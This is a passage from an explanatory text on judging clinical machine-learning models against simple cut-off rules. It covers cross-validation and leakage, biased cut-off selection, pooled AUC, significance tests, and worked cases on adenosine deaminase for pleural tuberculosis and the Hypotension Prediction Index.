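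The third comparison is harder to trust. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 180 of the 398 patients had acute injury. Yet each of the seven models, the algorithm and the discharge diagnoses has the same sensitivity, to two decimals, as in the full set, which had 334 cases. This is very unlikely to occur by chance in all nine methods, so the table probably contains an error.

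This subset is also the wrong one for judging the models, which are meant for patients without a recent creatinine result. The paper gives no separate figures for the 933 patients in this group. The reference diagnosis is least reliable for those with no earlier result at all, because any of them with long-standing kidney disease are counted as having acute injury.

The models beat the discharge diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.53 on the full set. Part of that gap comes from comparing a score with a yes-or-no answer. The random forest's AUC is 0.68 when its output is reduced to yes or no. Doctors don't write discharge summaries to record every kidney injury, and Chen and colleagues suggest that many were concentrating on more pressing conditions such as sepsis. The comparison therefore reflects what doctors write down more than whether they could tell acute from chronic kidney disease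 if asked.

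## Cross-validation, independent test sets and sampling error

The invented model's probabilities are correct by construction, so it has not mattered which patients it learned from. It does matter for a real model, because a flexible model makes fewer errors on its training patients than on new ones. A fair comparison needs predictions for patients the model hasn't seen, and enough of those patients to distinguish a real difference from chance.

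### Cross-validation step by step

*Cross-validation* produces such predictions without setting any patients aside for good. With five folds and the 1,000 invented patients, a researcher would:

1. divide the patients at random into five groups of 200, called folds, usually with 40 diseased patients in each;
2. fit the model to four folds and predict the risk of every patient in the fifth;
3. repeat step 2 four more times, leaving out a different fold each time;
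4. compare the 1,000 predictions with the reference standard.

Every prediction then comes from a model that was not fitted to that patient's data. The five models differ slightly, and a hospital would normally use a sixth, fitted to all 1,000 patients. Cross-validation therefore estimates how well the model-building method performs, and it tends to underestimate this slightly because each of the five models was fitted to only 800 patients. If some patients have several records, all of a patient's records must go into the same fold, or the model may do well just by identifying the patient.

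### Where information leaks

The cross-validation estimate is valid only if every step that uses the diagnoses is carried out on the training folds alone. Otherwise, information about the test patients reaches the model before the test, which is called *leakage*.

Cross-validation can overestimate a model's performance if its variables were chosen using all the patients. Suppose a study has 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients and 1,000 blood measurements, all unrelated to the disease. In a sample this small, the AUC of a useless measurement varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of the 1,000 will have an AUC of about 0.80 by chance. If the researcher picks that measurement using all 40 patients and then cross-validates, the AUC will still be close to 0.80, because the left-out patients were also used to pick it. If the researcher instead repeats the search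 within each set of training folds, the cross-validated AUC will be about 0.5 on average.

The same applies to tuning (choosing settings such as the depth of a tree), recalibration and picking a probability threshold. SMOTE, a method that balances a data set by inventing patients whose values lie between those of real ones, can cause another leak. If researchers use it before splitting the data, some invented training patients will be near-copies of real test patients.

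*Nested cross-validation* runs one cross-validation inside another so that tuning happens within the loop. Simson, Dutta and Bui (2026) used it in *MS-MLB* to compare eight kinds of model for detecting multiple sclerosis from gene activity in blood. For each of five outer folds, they divide the remaining patients into three inner folds, cross-validate every candidate setting on those, refit the best setting to all the remaining patients and only then predict the outer fold. Gene selection and SMOTE happen inside the same loop. With ten candidate settings, this takes 5 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 155 fits for each kind of model.

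The five outer models may use different settings and genes, which is expected because the estimate describes the whole procedure. Nested cross-validation doesn't remove every kind of selection, though. A researcher who compares eight procedures this way and reports only the best one has again selected and scored a procedure on the same data.

### A cut-off chosen on the same patients

A published cut-off needs no cross-validation because nothing is fitted to the new patients, so its sensitivity and specificity on all 1,000 are fair estimates. Choosing the cut-off on the study's own patients can inflate both. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that picked the cut-off with the highest Youden index. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 patients reported about 90% for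 each, and studies of 200 reported 86%.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pooled participants as the full population. The best cut-off in that population was a score of 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample.

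| People in each sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Sensitivity overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

The error in specificity stayed within one point because healthy people far outnumbered those with the condition. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average error in sensitivity was under one point at every sample size. All the samples came from one population, so differences between kinds of patients cannot explain why their cut-offs differed, although researchers often interpret such differences that way.

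To compare a model with a newly fitted cut-off, researchers should refit both the model and the cut-off on each set of training folds. If they cross-validate the model but fit the cut-off to all the patients, the comparison favours the rule. Comparing a published cut-off with a model scored on its own training patients favours the model, usually by much more, because a model with hundreds of parameters can fit far more noise than a single cut-off can.

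### Combining the folds

The Brier score averages one squared error per patient, so it can be calculated across all patients even though their predictions came from different models. Accuracy can be calculated the same way, but researchers sometimes average the accuracies of the folds instead. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one fold of 10 patients at 90% accuracy and another of 90 patients at 80%. The average over folds is 85%, but 81% of all patients are classified correctly. The F1 score is 73.3% when averaged over folds and 79.6% when calculated from the combined counts.

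AUC is harder to estimate by cross-validation because it compares patients with each other. If the predictions from all folds are pooled into one ROC curve, some diseased patients scored by one model are compared with healthy patients scored by another, and one model's predictions may be slightly higher overall than the other's.

The extreme case is *leave-one-out* cross-validation, in which every fold is a single patient. Suppose a model ignores all patient data and predicts the prevalence among its training patients. With 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients, it predicts 9/19, or 0.47, when a diseased patient is left out and 10/19, or 0.53, when a healthy patient is left out. Every diseased patient gets a lower score than every healthy one, so the pooled AUC is 0, although a model that uses no patient data should have an AUC of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy is also 0. Its Brier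 score is 0.277, only slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for everyone.

Real models show a weaker version of this effect. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested three kinds of model on random data, where a fair AUC is 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty that pulls its predictions towards the average had a mean pooled AUC of 0.23, while random forests had 0.48. On 49 public data sets, penalised logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with their correction, which removes one randomly chosen training patient of the opposite class to the held-out patient each time. In the 10-and-10 example, this correction would make every prediction 9/18 and the AUC 0.5. In four published medical analyses that they repeated, the correction raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

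Larger folds with equal prevalence remove most of the bias in the pooled AUC. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) includes a test on eye-movement data in which the labels for native and non-native readers were shuffled, so an unbiased AUC would average 0.5. The pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones. Calculating the AUC within each fold and averaging gave 0.49 to 0.51.

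Averaging the AUCs of separate folds is unreliable when the folds are small. A fold with two diseased and seven healthy patients contains only 14 diseased-healthy pairs, so its AUC is very unstable, and a fold with no diseased patients has no AUC. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) recommends leaving out one diseased and one healthy patient at a time and checking whether the model ranks that pair correctly, so that both scores come from the same model. This takes 100 model fits for 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients but 160,000 for the invented data, where five balanced folds are good enough.

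Pooling is still common. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), on software for analysing medical images, describes pooling ten folds into one ROC curve, on the grounds that this is known to minimise bias. For AUC, the evidence suggests that pooling increases bias. In a comparison with a fixed cut-off, this bias affects only the model, because the rule is the same in every fold.

### What an independent test set adds

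Cross-validation, like a single random split, tests a model on patients from the same hospitals and years as its training patients. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, call this internal validation. *External validation* uses patients whose data were not used to build the model, and it is most informative when they come from another place or time. Testing on new patients can reveal that a model relies on patterns specific to one hospital, such as the test-ordering patterns in the Seoul tumour study.

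Moving both invented methods to a clinic where the prevalence is 5% instead of 20% affects each measure differently. Suppose the diseased and the healthy patients each look the same as before, and nobody recalibrates either method, so the rule keeps its old group frequencies of 7.3% and 78%.

| Measure | Rule at 20% | Model at 20% | Rule at 5% | Model at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.825 | 0.887 |
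| Accuracy (model's threshold 0.5) | 0.900 | 0.872 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| Positive predictive value (same threshold) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

The AUC doesn't change, but the accuracy and net benefit rankings reverse. Both Brier scores improve, which is misleading. Predicting 5% for everyone would score 0.0475, slightly better than either method, because both now overstate the risk. Only 46% of patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.80 have the disease. Recalibration would lower the Brier scores to 0.035 for the rule and 0.037 for the model, and raise the model's net benefit to 0.026, still below the rule's.

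In practice, the patients usually differ as well, which also changes sensitivity, specificity and AUC through the spectrum effect. A laboratory that uses a different assay may also need a different cut-off.

### How large a difference could be luck

Even an independent test set gives only an estimate of performance. If a method detects 70% of 60 diseased patients, the standard error of its sensitivity is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 0.059, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.82. With 200 diseased patients, the interval narrows to about 0.64 to 0.76. Adding healthy patients doesn't make the sensitivity estimate more precise, so at a prevalence of 3.5% a study needs about 1,700 people to include 60 with the disease.

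Two methods tested on the same patients need a paired comparison, since both tend to get the easy patients right. *McNemar's test* does this for yes-or-no answers by counting only the patients on whom exactly one method is right. The invented rule makes 100 mistakes and the model at a threshold of 0.5 makes 128. Suppose they share 40 of these. The rule alone is then wrong about 60 patients and the model alone about 88, and the test statistic is

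$$\frac{(88-60)^2}{88+60} = 5.3$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the rule's higher accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The test counts false positives and false negatives equally when run on all the patients, as accuracy does. Running it on only the diseased patients compares the two sensitivities.

*DeLong's test* compares two AUCs. For each diseased patient, it calculates the share of healthy patients whom a method ranks lower, with ties counting half, and takes the difference between the two methods. It does the same in reverse for each healthy patient. If *s*² is the variance of these differences within each group, then

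$$\text{variance of the AUC difference} \approx \frac{s^2_{\text{diseased}}}{n_{\text{diseased}}} + \frac{s^2_{\text{healthy}}}{n_{\text{healthy}}}$$

The invented measurement has an AUC of 0.904 and the model 0.887. If the two scores are independent among diseased patients and among healthy patients, the difference between the AUCs has a standard error of about 0.019 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.05. A thousand patients are therefore too few to show which ranks patients better.

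DeLong's test fails for nested models, where one model contains all the variables of the other and adds new ones. This matters for a threshold rule because a natural question is whether other information adds anything to the measurement. If the new variables are useless, the larger model fitted to the same patients gives almost the same scores as the smaller one, and the AUC difference no longer follows the normal distribution that the test assumes. The test is then far too cautious and can miss a variable that helps. It is better to test the new variable's contribution directly in the regression with a likelihood-ratio test, or to fix both formulas and run DeLong's test on new patients. The test also requires each method to be one fixed formula, so it isn't strictly valid for pooled cross-validation scores.

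The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods on any measure, including the Brier score and net benefit. Each repetition draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates the difference using both methods' predictions for those patients. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. This interval reflects chance variation in which patients were tested. To include variation in which patients trained the model, one also has to resample the training patients and refit the model in every repetition.

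### A warning from 29 patients

Simson and colleagues had data on 144 people, 99 with multiple sclerosis and 45 healthy. They set aside 29 at random and ran nested cross-validation on the rest. They ranked models using a score of their own, out of 100, which combines AUC, sensitivity, specificity and other measures.

| Model | Nested cross-validation score | Score on the 29 | Rank on the 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
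| Support vector machine | 77.6 | 87.0 | 6th |
| Neural network | 76.2 | 91.2 | 2nd |
| Logistic regression | 75.8 | 90.3 | 4th |

Gradient boosting scored highest on the 29 people, with 93.8. Its sensitivity was 0.950 (19 out of 20) and its specificity was 0.778 (7 out of 9), so one more false alarm would have lowered the specificity by 11 percentage points. The exact 95% interval for 7 out of 9 runs from 0.40 to 0.97. The support vector machine found the same number of cases as gradient boosting, and their false alarm counts differed by two.

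The AUC of 0.989 comes from only 20 patients and 9 controls, which make 180 pairs, and the model ranked 178 of them correctly. Its bootstrap interval of 0.947 to 1.000 is probably too narrow, because resampling the same 29 people can't produce a kind of patient who wasn't among them. All the models in the table scored 9 to 15 points higher on these 29 people than in cross-validation, which suggests that the split happened to set aside patients who were easy to classify. Simson and colleagues advise reading both results together and call for external validation. The cross-validated figures deserve more weight because they rest on 115 people.

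### Adenosine deaminase in pleural fluid

Tests for tuberculosis in the fluid around a lung show most of these problems. Lymphocytes, the white blood cells that collect there in tuberculosis, produce the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA), and doctors commonly treat a level above 40 units per litre as a sign of the disease. *Adenosine deaminase for diagnosis of tuberculous pleural effusion* (Aggarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) pooled 174 studies with 27,009 patients. In the 65 studies with cut-offs from 36 to 44 units per litre, sensitivity was 0.93 and specificity was 0.90.

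They rated all 174 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the researchers hadn't fixed the cut-off in advance or didn't mention blinding. Sensitivity should fall and specificity should rise as the cut-off rises, yet studies with cut-offs below 36 and studies with cut-offs of 45 to 65 had the same pooled sensitivity (0.91) and almost the same pooled specificity (0.89 and 0.90). One likely reason is that many teams picked whatever cut-off suited their own patients and assay.

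Ren, Hu and Xu's *Identifying tuberculous pleural effusion using artificial intelligence machine learning algorithms* (2019) studied 443 patients in Shanghai, 192 of them with tuberculosis. They split the patients at random 20 times, training on 70% and testing on 30%. A random forest with 28 variables had an average accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 84.7% for ADA alone. They had chosen the 28 variables using all 443 patients, including those later used for testing. This leak favours the forest, but it is probably small because they dropped only 8 of 36 variables. They had also fitted the ADA cut-off to all 443 patients, which favours the rule slightly.

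Ren and colleagues used an ADA cut-off of 17.5 instead of the usual 40, which would have missed the three quarters of tuberculosis patients whose levels were 40 or less. The median level in tuberculosis was 26 in Shanghai and 72 in the Basque studies described next, but the laboratories used different assays. Ren and colleagues then tested a smaller random forest on 27 new patients. It found all 7 tuberculosis cases and misclassified 2 of the other 20, but they do not report how ADA performed on the same patients.

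Garcia-Zamalloa, Vicente and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy of adenosine deaminase for pleural tuberculosis*, compared six kinds of model with the rule on 230 patients with lymphocyte-rich pleural fluid from the Basque province of Gipuzkoa. They used 184 patients for five-fold cross-validation and kept 46 for testing, 9 of whom had tuberculosis. The support vector machine had the highest cross-validated accuracy, at 97% against 93% for ADA at 40. However, the team tuned the models and chose their thresholds on the same predictions it reported, while the rule's cut-off was fixed beforehand. On the 46 test patients, the support vector machine's accuracy fell to 93%, and logistic regression and a decision tree led with 96%, a difference of one patient.

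The external validation came four years later, in *Machine learning for predicting the diagnosis of tuberculous versus malignant pleural effusion* (Garcia-Zamalloa, Arnay and colleagues, 2025). The six models were trained on 273 Gipuzkoa patients from 2013 to 2022, 49 of whom had tuberculosis. They were tested on 360 patients from 1996 to 2012 in Bajo Deba, a district of the same province. Tuberculosis was more common then, and 104 of the 360 had it. The test therefore mainly measured how the models performed in an earlier period with a higher prevalence. The rule required ADA above 40 and at least 50% lymphocytes, but every patient already met the lymphocyte condition.

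| Method | Accuracy, Gipuzkoa (cross-validation) | Accuracy, Bajo Deba | Sensitivity, Bajo Deba | Specificity, Bajo Deba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA rule | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
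| Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Four of the six models were more accurate than the rule where the team had built them, but none was more accurate than the rule in Bajo Deba. The paper still concludes that machine learning was more accurate, largely because three of the models had a higher positive predictive value than the rule's 0.92. The neural network reached 0.96 by classifying fewer patients as positive. Compared with the rule, it produced about 4 fewer false positives but missed about 11 more cases of tuberculosis, which is a poor trade-off for a treatable infection.

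The rule's lead in accuracy is not evidence that it is better either. It classified 344 of the 360 patients correctly, and the support vector machine classified two or three fewer correctly. Even if those two or three were the only patients on whom the methods disagreed, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of at least 0.25.

The models lost sensitivity partly because of age. In Bajo Deba, some patients aged about 80 with ADA slightly above 40 had tuberculosis. Most such patients in the training data had cancer or another disease, and the models had learned that pattern, so they missed some of the tuberculosis cases. The rule doesn't use age, so it wasn't subject to this error.

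Incorporation bias also helped the rule, because patients in the Bajo Deba group could be classified as having tuberculosis based on an ADA above 40 and full recovery on tuberculosis drugs. The models also used ADA, so they shared some of this advantage. The study compares only yes-or-no classifications, so it doesn't show whether the models' probabilities would rank patients better or help with doubtful cases.

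### Where machine learning's advantage appeared

The pattern in the ADA studies, an advantage that shrinks under stricter testing, also appears across a larger literature. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting diagnoses or outcomes. They checked each of 282 comparisons for five problems, including unclear or biased validation and the use of different variables for the two methods. They then compared AUCs on the log-odds scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)).

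| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) |

An advantage of 0.34 on the logit scale would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. Leakage is a plausible cause because it favors more flexible methods. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or possibly biased for at least one method, often because the researchers had tuned models or selected variables on all the data.

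The average difference in AUC was zero, but the interval around it was wide. Where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, the true AUC of machine learning could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. The average also includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other kinds of machine learning. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, a small number for methods that need a lot of data. The review therefore shows that machine learning had no general advantage on modest-sized tables of clinical data, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for a particular method on a large data set.

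Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make some of these points in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*. The review compared only AUCs, because 56 of the 71 studies didn't address calibration and only one used a decision curve. It also didn't examine whether sample size or tuning explained the differences. They argue that no method is best everywhere, and that a model's *stability* matters too, meaning whether a model developed on a new sample of the same size would give the same patient a similar risk. Random forests may need more than 20 times as many cases per variable as logistic regression to perform steadily. They mainly recommend investing in better data instead of more complex models. This is reasonable, but the article is a viewpoint and doesn't measure how much models would improve with better data.

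PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published the same year, is a checklist for bias in any prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The second set covers whether they avoided leakage between training and test data, repeated every modelling step inside cross-validation, and assessed calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination. The use of ADA in the Bajo Deba diagnoses would count against that study on another question, whether the diagnosis was made without knowledge of the predictors. Van Calster and Collins co-wrote both the 2019 review and the checklist, so the checklist is not independent support for the review's findings.

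The checklist assesses one model at a time, and none of its 34 questions is about the method the model is compared with. A study could satisfy all of them and still fit the simple rule's cut-off to the test patients, or compare the model's AUC with that of a yes-or-no rule.

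## A blood-pressure alarm compared with the Hypotension Prediction Index

During major surgery, anaesthetists monitor the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. A pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) is called *hypotension*, and patients with longer or deeper falls more often have kidney and heart injuries afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial model that warns of these falls minutes ahead. Although it predicts an event rather than diagnosing a disease, it can be compared with a simple rule in the same way. The natural rule for comparison is an alarm that sounds when the current pressure drops below a cut-off slightly above 65 mmHg.

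Edwards Lifesciences, an American medical-device company, created the index and built it into a bedside monitor. The developers calculated 3,022 features from the shape of the pressure wave, formed about 2.6 million combinations of them and kept 23. A logistic regression turns these into a number from 0 to 100, and the monitor sounds an alarm at 85. In 2018 the developers reported that the index had an AUC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead in patients who were not in its training data. They compared it with the change in pressure over the previous few minutes, but not with the pressure itself.

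### How the original study chose its cases

The developers defined a hypotensive event as at least one minute with every reading below 65 mmHg. A positive data point was the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an event, whatever the pressure was at that moment. A negative data point was the middle reading of a 30-minute stretch in which every reading was above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any event. If a patient spent an hour at 70 mmHg without falling further, that hour therefore contributed nothing to the test.

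In data selected this way, every reading of 75 or below comes before hypotension. An alarm set at 75 would produce no false positives, because the developers had removed all the cases that could have caused them.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed the problem from the published ROC curve. At one threshold, the index had a specificity of about 100% and a sensitivity above 60%, so hypotension always followed an index value above that threshold. An accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, calls such accuracy "arguably unlikely" in an operating theatre, where blood loss, surgical handling of tissue and anaesthetic drugs can lower the pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare the problem to removing everyone under 60 from the group without hypotension. A model could then predict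 hypotension for every remaining patient under 60 and always be right.

They used simulated pressures to show the effect on the ROC curve, and a similar example shows roughly how large it can be. Suppose the current pressure averages 75 mmHg before hypotension and 85 mmHg otherwise, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in both groups. The current pressure then has an AUC of 0.76. Removing the readings below 75 mmHg that were not followed by hypotension, about a sixth of the negatives, raises the AUC to 0.84. An alarm below 75 mmHg would then detect half of the events with no false alarms.

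The selection also limited what the model could learn. If a pressure below 75 always means hypotension in the training data, no other feature of the pressure wave can improve the prediction there. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore expected the index to be almost a one-to-one conversion of the current pressure, and later measurements support them. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* is a review that classes the selection as data leakage. It cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the simultaneous pressure was 0.99. Two methods that put the readings in nearly the same order will have nearly the same AUC.

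Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later validation studies. Three used the original study's method of selecting negative cases, and three others had similar curves but did not say how they selected their negative cases. Only one of the eight compared the index with current pressure. That study, *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020), covered 255 surgical patients. The index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead clearly better than pressure did, with an AUC of 0.926 against 0.807. Although Vistisen co-wrote the study, he and Enevoldsen could not tell from its methods section why only the index's curve had the suspicious shape.

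### The makers count every reading

The makers replied with a larger analysis. *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine studies with 2,022 patients and about 4.2 million readings, each averaged over 20 seconds. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, and at least seven others had received fees or research funding from it.

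They analysed the data in two ways. The backward analysis repeated the original selection. The forward analysis started from every usable reading outside a hypotensive event and checked whether hypotension followed within 5, 10 or 15 minutes. It counted a patient who stayed at 70 as a negative, so an alarm for that patient was a false alarm. These are the AUCs for patients with a pressure sensor inside an artery.

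| Minutes ahead | Index, backward | Index, forward | Current pressure, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues correctly conclude that the index predicts hypotension well whichever method is used, since its AUC stayed above 0.9. But the last column matters more for a hospital deciding whether to buy it. The current pressure, which every such patient's monitor already displays, did at least as well at all three intervals. The confidence intervals overlap (0.912 to 0.933 for the index and 0.920 to 0.940 for pressure at five minutes), so the data show no visible advantage for the index but don't show that pressure is better. This evidence against an advantage is more convincing because it comes from people with an interest in the opposite result.

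The small fall in the index's AUC is weaker evidence than it seems that the original selection was harmless, because counting every reading made the test harder in one way but easier in two others. The backward analysis uses readings taken exactly five minutes before an event, while the forward analysis also includes readings taken seconds before one, which are much easier to classify. The forward analysis also includes long periods when patients were nowhere near hypotension, and these easy negatives raise the AUC through the spectrum effect.

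The index's forward AUC of 0.923 is close to its 0.926 in the 2020 study, but the AUC of blood pressure rose from 0.807 to 0.932. The patients and methods differed between the studies, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise. But the index's large lead in 2020 came from a low AUC for blood pressure that the makers' own larger study didn't reproduce.

Davies and colleagues also defend leaving out pressures between 65 and 75, which they call a "grey zone". Studies disagree about where in this range harm begins, and researchers use similar zones for other tests, such as natriuretic peptide in heart failure. A grey zone can be reasonable when a patient's true state is uncertain, but here the outcome was certain because the monitor recorded whether the pressure fell below 65. Removing the zone from the negative cases mainly removed the patients for whom an early alarm is most likely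 to be false.

### A reclassification score that favoured the index

In the same article, the index was ahead on one measure, the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which rises when a new method moves events to a higher category and non-events to a lower one. The NRI was 7.6% in the index's favour when events and non-events had equal weight, and 45% when Davies and colleagues weighted non-events more heavily, at a ratio of 10 to 1.

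If the only categories are "alarm" and "no alarm", moving events up raises sensitivity and moving non-events down raises specificity. The equally weighted NRI is then

$$\text{NRI} = (Se_{\text{index}} - Se_{\text{pressure}}) + (Sp_{\text{index}} - Sp_{\text{pressure}})$$

which is the difference between the two methods' Youden indices. The article gives a sensitivity and specificity for each method at its best cut-off. Five minutes ahead, they are 87% and 84% for the index and 86% and 86% for pressure, so the NRI is 0.01 − 0.02, or −1%. It is also −1% at 10 and 15 minutes. A positive NRI must therefore come from other cut-offs or from more categories, which the main text of the article doesn't specify.

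The choice of cut-offs can produce an NRI of this size without any new information. In the invented example, the measurement has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 at the usual cut-off. Moving the cut-off down one band changes these to 0.88 and 0.845. Treated as a new test, the lower cut-off has an NRI of 0.18 − 0.105, or 7.5%, over the usual one, although both use the same laboratory measurement. The AUC avoids this problem because it covers every cut-off, so pressure can have a higher AUC even when the NRI favours the index.

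The weights can change the result even more. In the invented example, multiplying the non-event part by ten turns 7.5% into −87%, and multiplying the event part by ten turns it into 170%. Even with equal weights, an NRI can range from −200% to 200%, so it isn't a percentage of anything, and an NRI of 45% doesn't mean that the index corrected 45% of the errors.

A weight is supposed to express how bad each kind of error is, and the ratio of 10 to 1 is hard to defend on that basis. If a needless treatment did ten times as much harm as a missed event, then under the rule *H*/(*H* + *B*) a doctor should act only when the risk of hypotension exceeded 10/11, or 91%. Alarms from both methods are right about a third of the time, so that doctor should ignore them. If the ratio applies to the two rates rather than to individual patients, the implied threshold depends on how common hypotension is. When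 one reading in eleven precedes an event, the threshold is 50%, still well above the proportion of alarms that are right with either method.

The NRI can also favour a model that gets risk wrong. The distorted version of the invented model overstates every probability. At a threshold of 50%, it flags 240 patients, compared with 120 for the original. Its sensitivity is 0.27 higher and its specificity is 0.08 lower, so the NRI is about 19% in its favour. But its net benefit at that threshold is lower, at 0.060 compared with 0.072. For the index, a decision curve with a line for current pressure would have shown whether the index improves on pressure, which the NRI was meant to measure, at whatever thresholds anaesthetists consider reasonable.

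### Two alarms that sound together

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, ran the index alongside routine monitoring in 100 patients having noncardiac surgery. They compared it with three simple predictors: the current blood pressure, a straight-line extension of its recent trend, and the change in pressure, which is the kind of comparator the original study had used.

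| Predictor of hypotension within 5 minutes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hypotension Prediction Index | 0.89 |
| Current pressure | 0.88 |
| Pressure extended in a straight line | 0.85 |
| Change in pressure | 0.66 |

Anyone who saw only the first and last rows would think the index was a large advance. The last row shows how much better a weak comparator can make a model look, even when both use the same data.

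The two alarms also performed similarly at a single operating point. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index at its standard setting and 32.9% for a pressure below 72 mmHg. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index alarm 97% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their similarity, because both alarms are silent for most of an operation. If each sounded 15% of the time, 97% agreement would mean that they overlapped for only about 90% of their alarm time. Even so, Mulder and colleagues reasonably conclude that a cut-off of 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the index's alarm.

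The result has a precedent in a 2009 competition to predict long episodes of low pressure in intensive care, described in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues, 2025). The winning methods simply used the pressure shortly before the prediction period and reached a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%. In the studies the paper reviews, more advanced machine learning rarely did much better than logistic regression, and no other patient data were as useful as the current pressure. One study found that adding recent averages and the variability of the pressure raised the AUC by about 10%, so a model might still improve on a cut-off.

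### Does the defence separate the index from the rule?

Davies and colleagues argue that the high AUC of pressure is a statistical artefact. To reach 65 mmHg, a patient's pressure has to pass through 70 and 67, so current pressure inevitably predicts future pressure. They show that the same is true of other signals. Current heart rate, for example, predicts whether heart rate will be below 60 beats a minute ten minutes later with an AUC of 0.973.

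Blood pressure is continuous, so the current reading helps to predict later pressure, and an AUC of 0.93 is less impressive here than it would be for a diagnosis. Pressure still belongs in the comparison because, unlike a test that helps to define the disease it detects, the current reading exists before the outcome does, and an anaesthetist can act on it. The index also benefits from this continuity, because the software calculates it from the same pressure wave. A model should have to beat the AUC that comes from continuity alone, even if that AUC is high.

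Their other argument concerns overtreatment. Among readings of exactly 72 mmHg, only 18% led to hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every patient at 72 would be unnecessary 82% of the time. But these are the least risky readings that a 72 mmHg alarm would catch. The alarm also sounds at 70 or 67, where the risk is higher, which helps explain why its overall predictive value in Mulder's study was 33%. A fair comparison would set the 18% beside the share of index readings at exactly 85 that led to hypotension, but Davies and colleagues don't make that comparison. Mukkamala and colleagues report from the supplement to the same article that the index's predictive value near 85 was below 30% for hypotension five minutes ahead. Most of its alarms near 85 would therefore also lead to unnecessary treatment if doctors treated every one.

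Whether 18% is too low depends on the harm of treatment. By the threshold formula, treating at a risk of 18% is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one episode outweighs the harm of about 4.6 needless treatments. Davies and colleagues are right to raise the concern, since studies have linked higher doses of drugs that raise blood pressure to worse outcomes. The concern applies to both alarms, however.

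They also deny that the index merely tracks pressure. Mean pressure isn't one of its 23 features, and at a pressure of 75 the index can take any value from 7 to 98. But that range reveals little about how often the extremes occur, and a combination of features can reproduce the mean pressure without including it. Davies and colleagues found that pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The remaining variation could reflect other information, but the forward AUCs suggest that this information adds little to the prediction.

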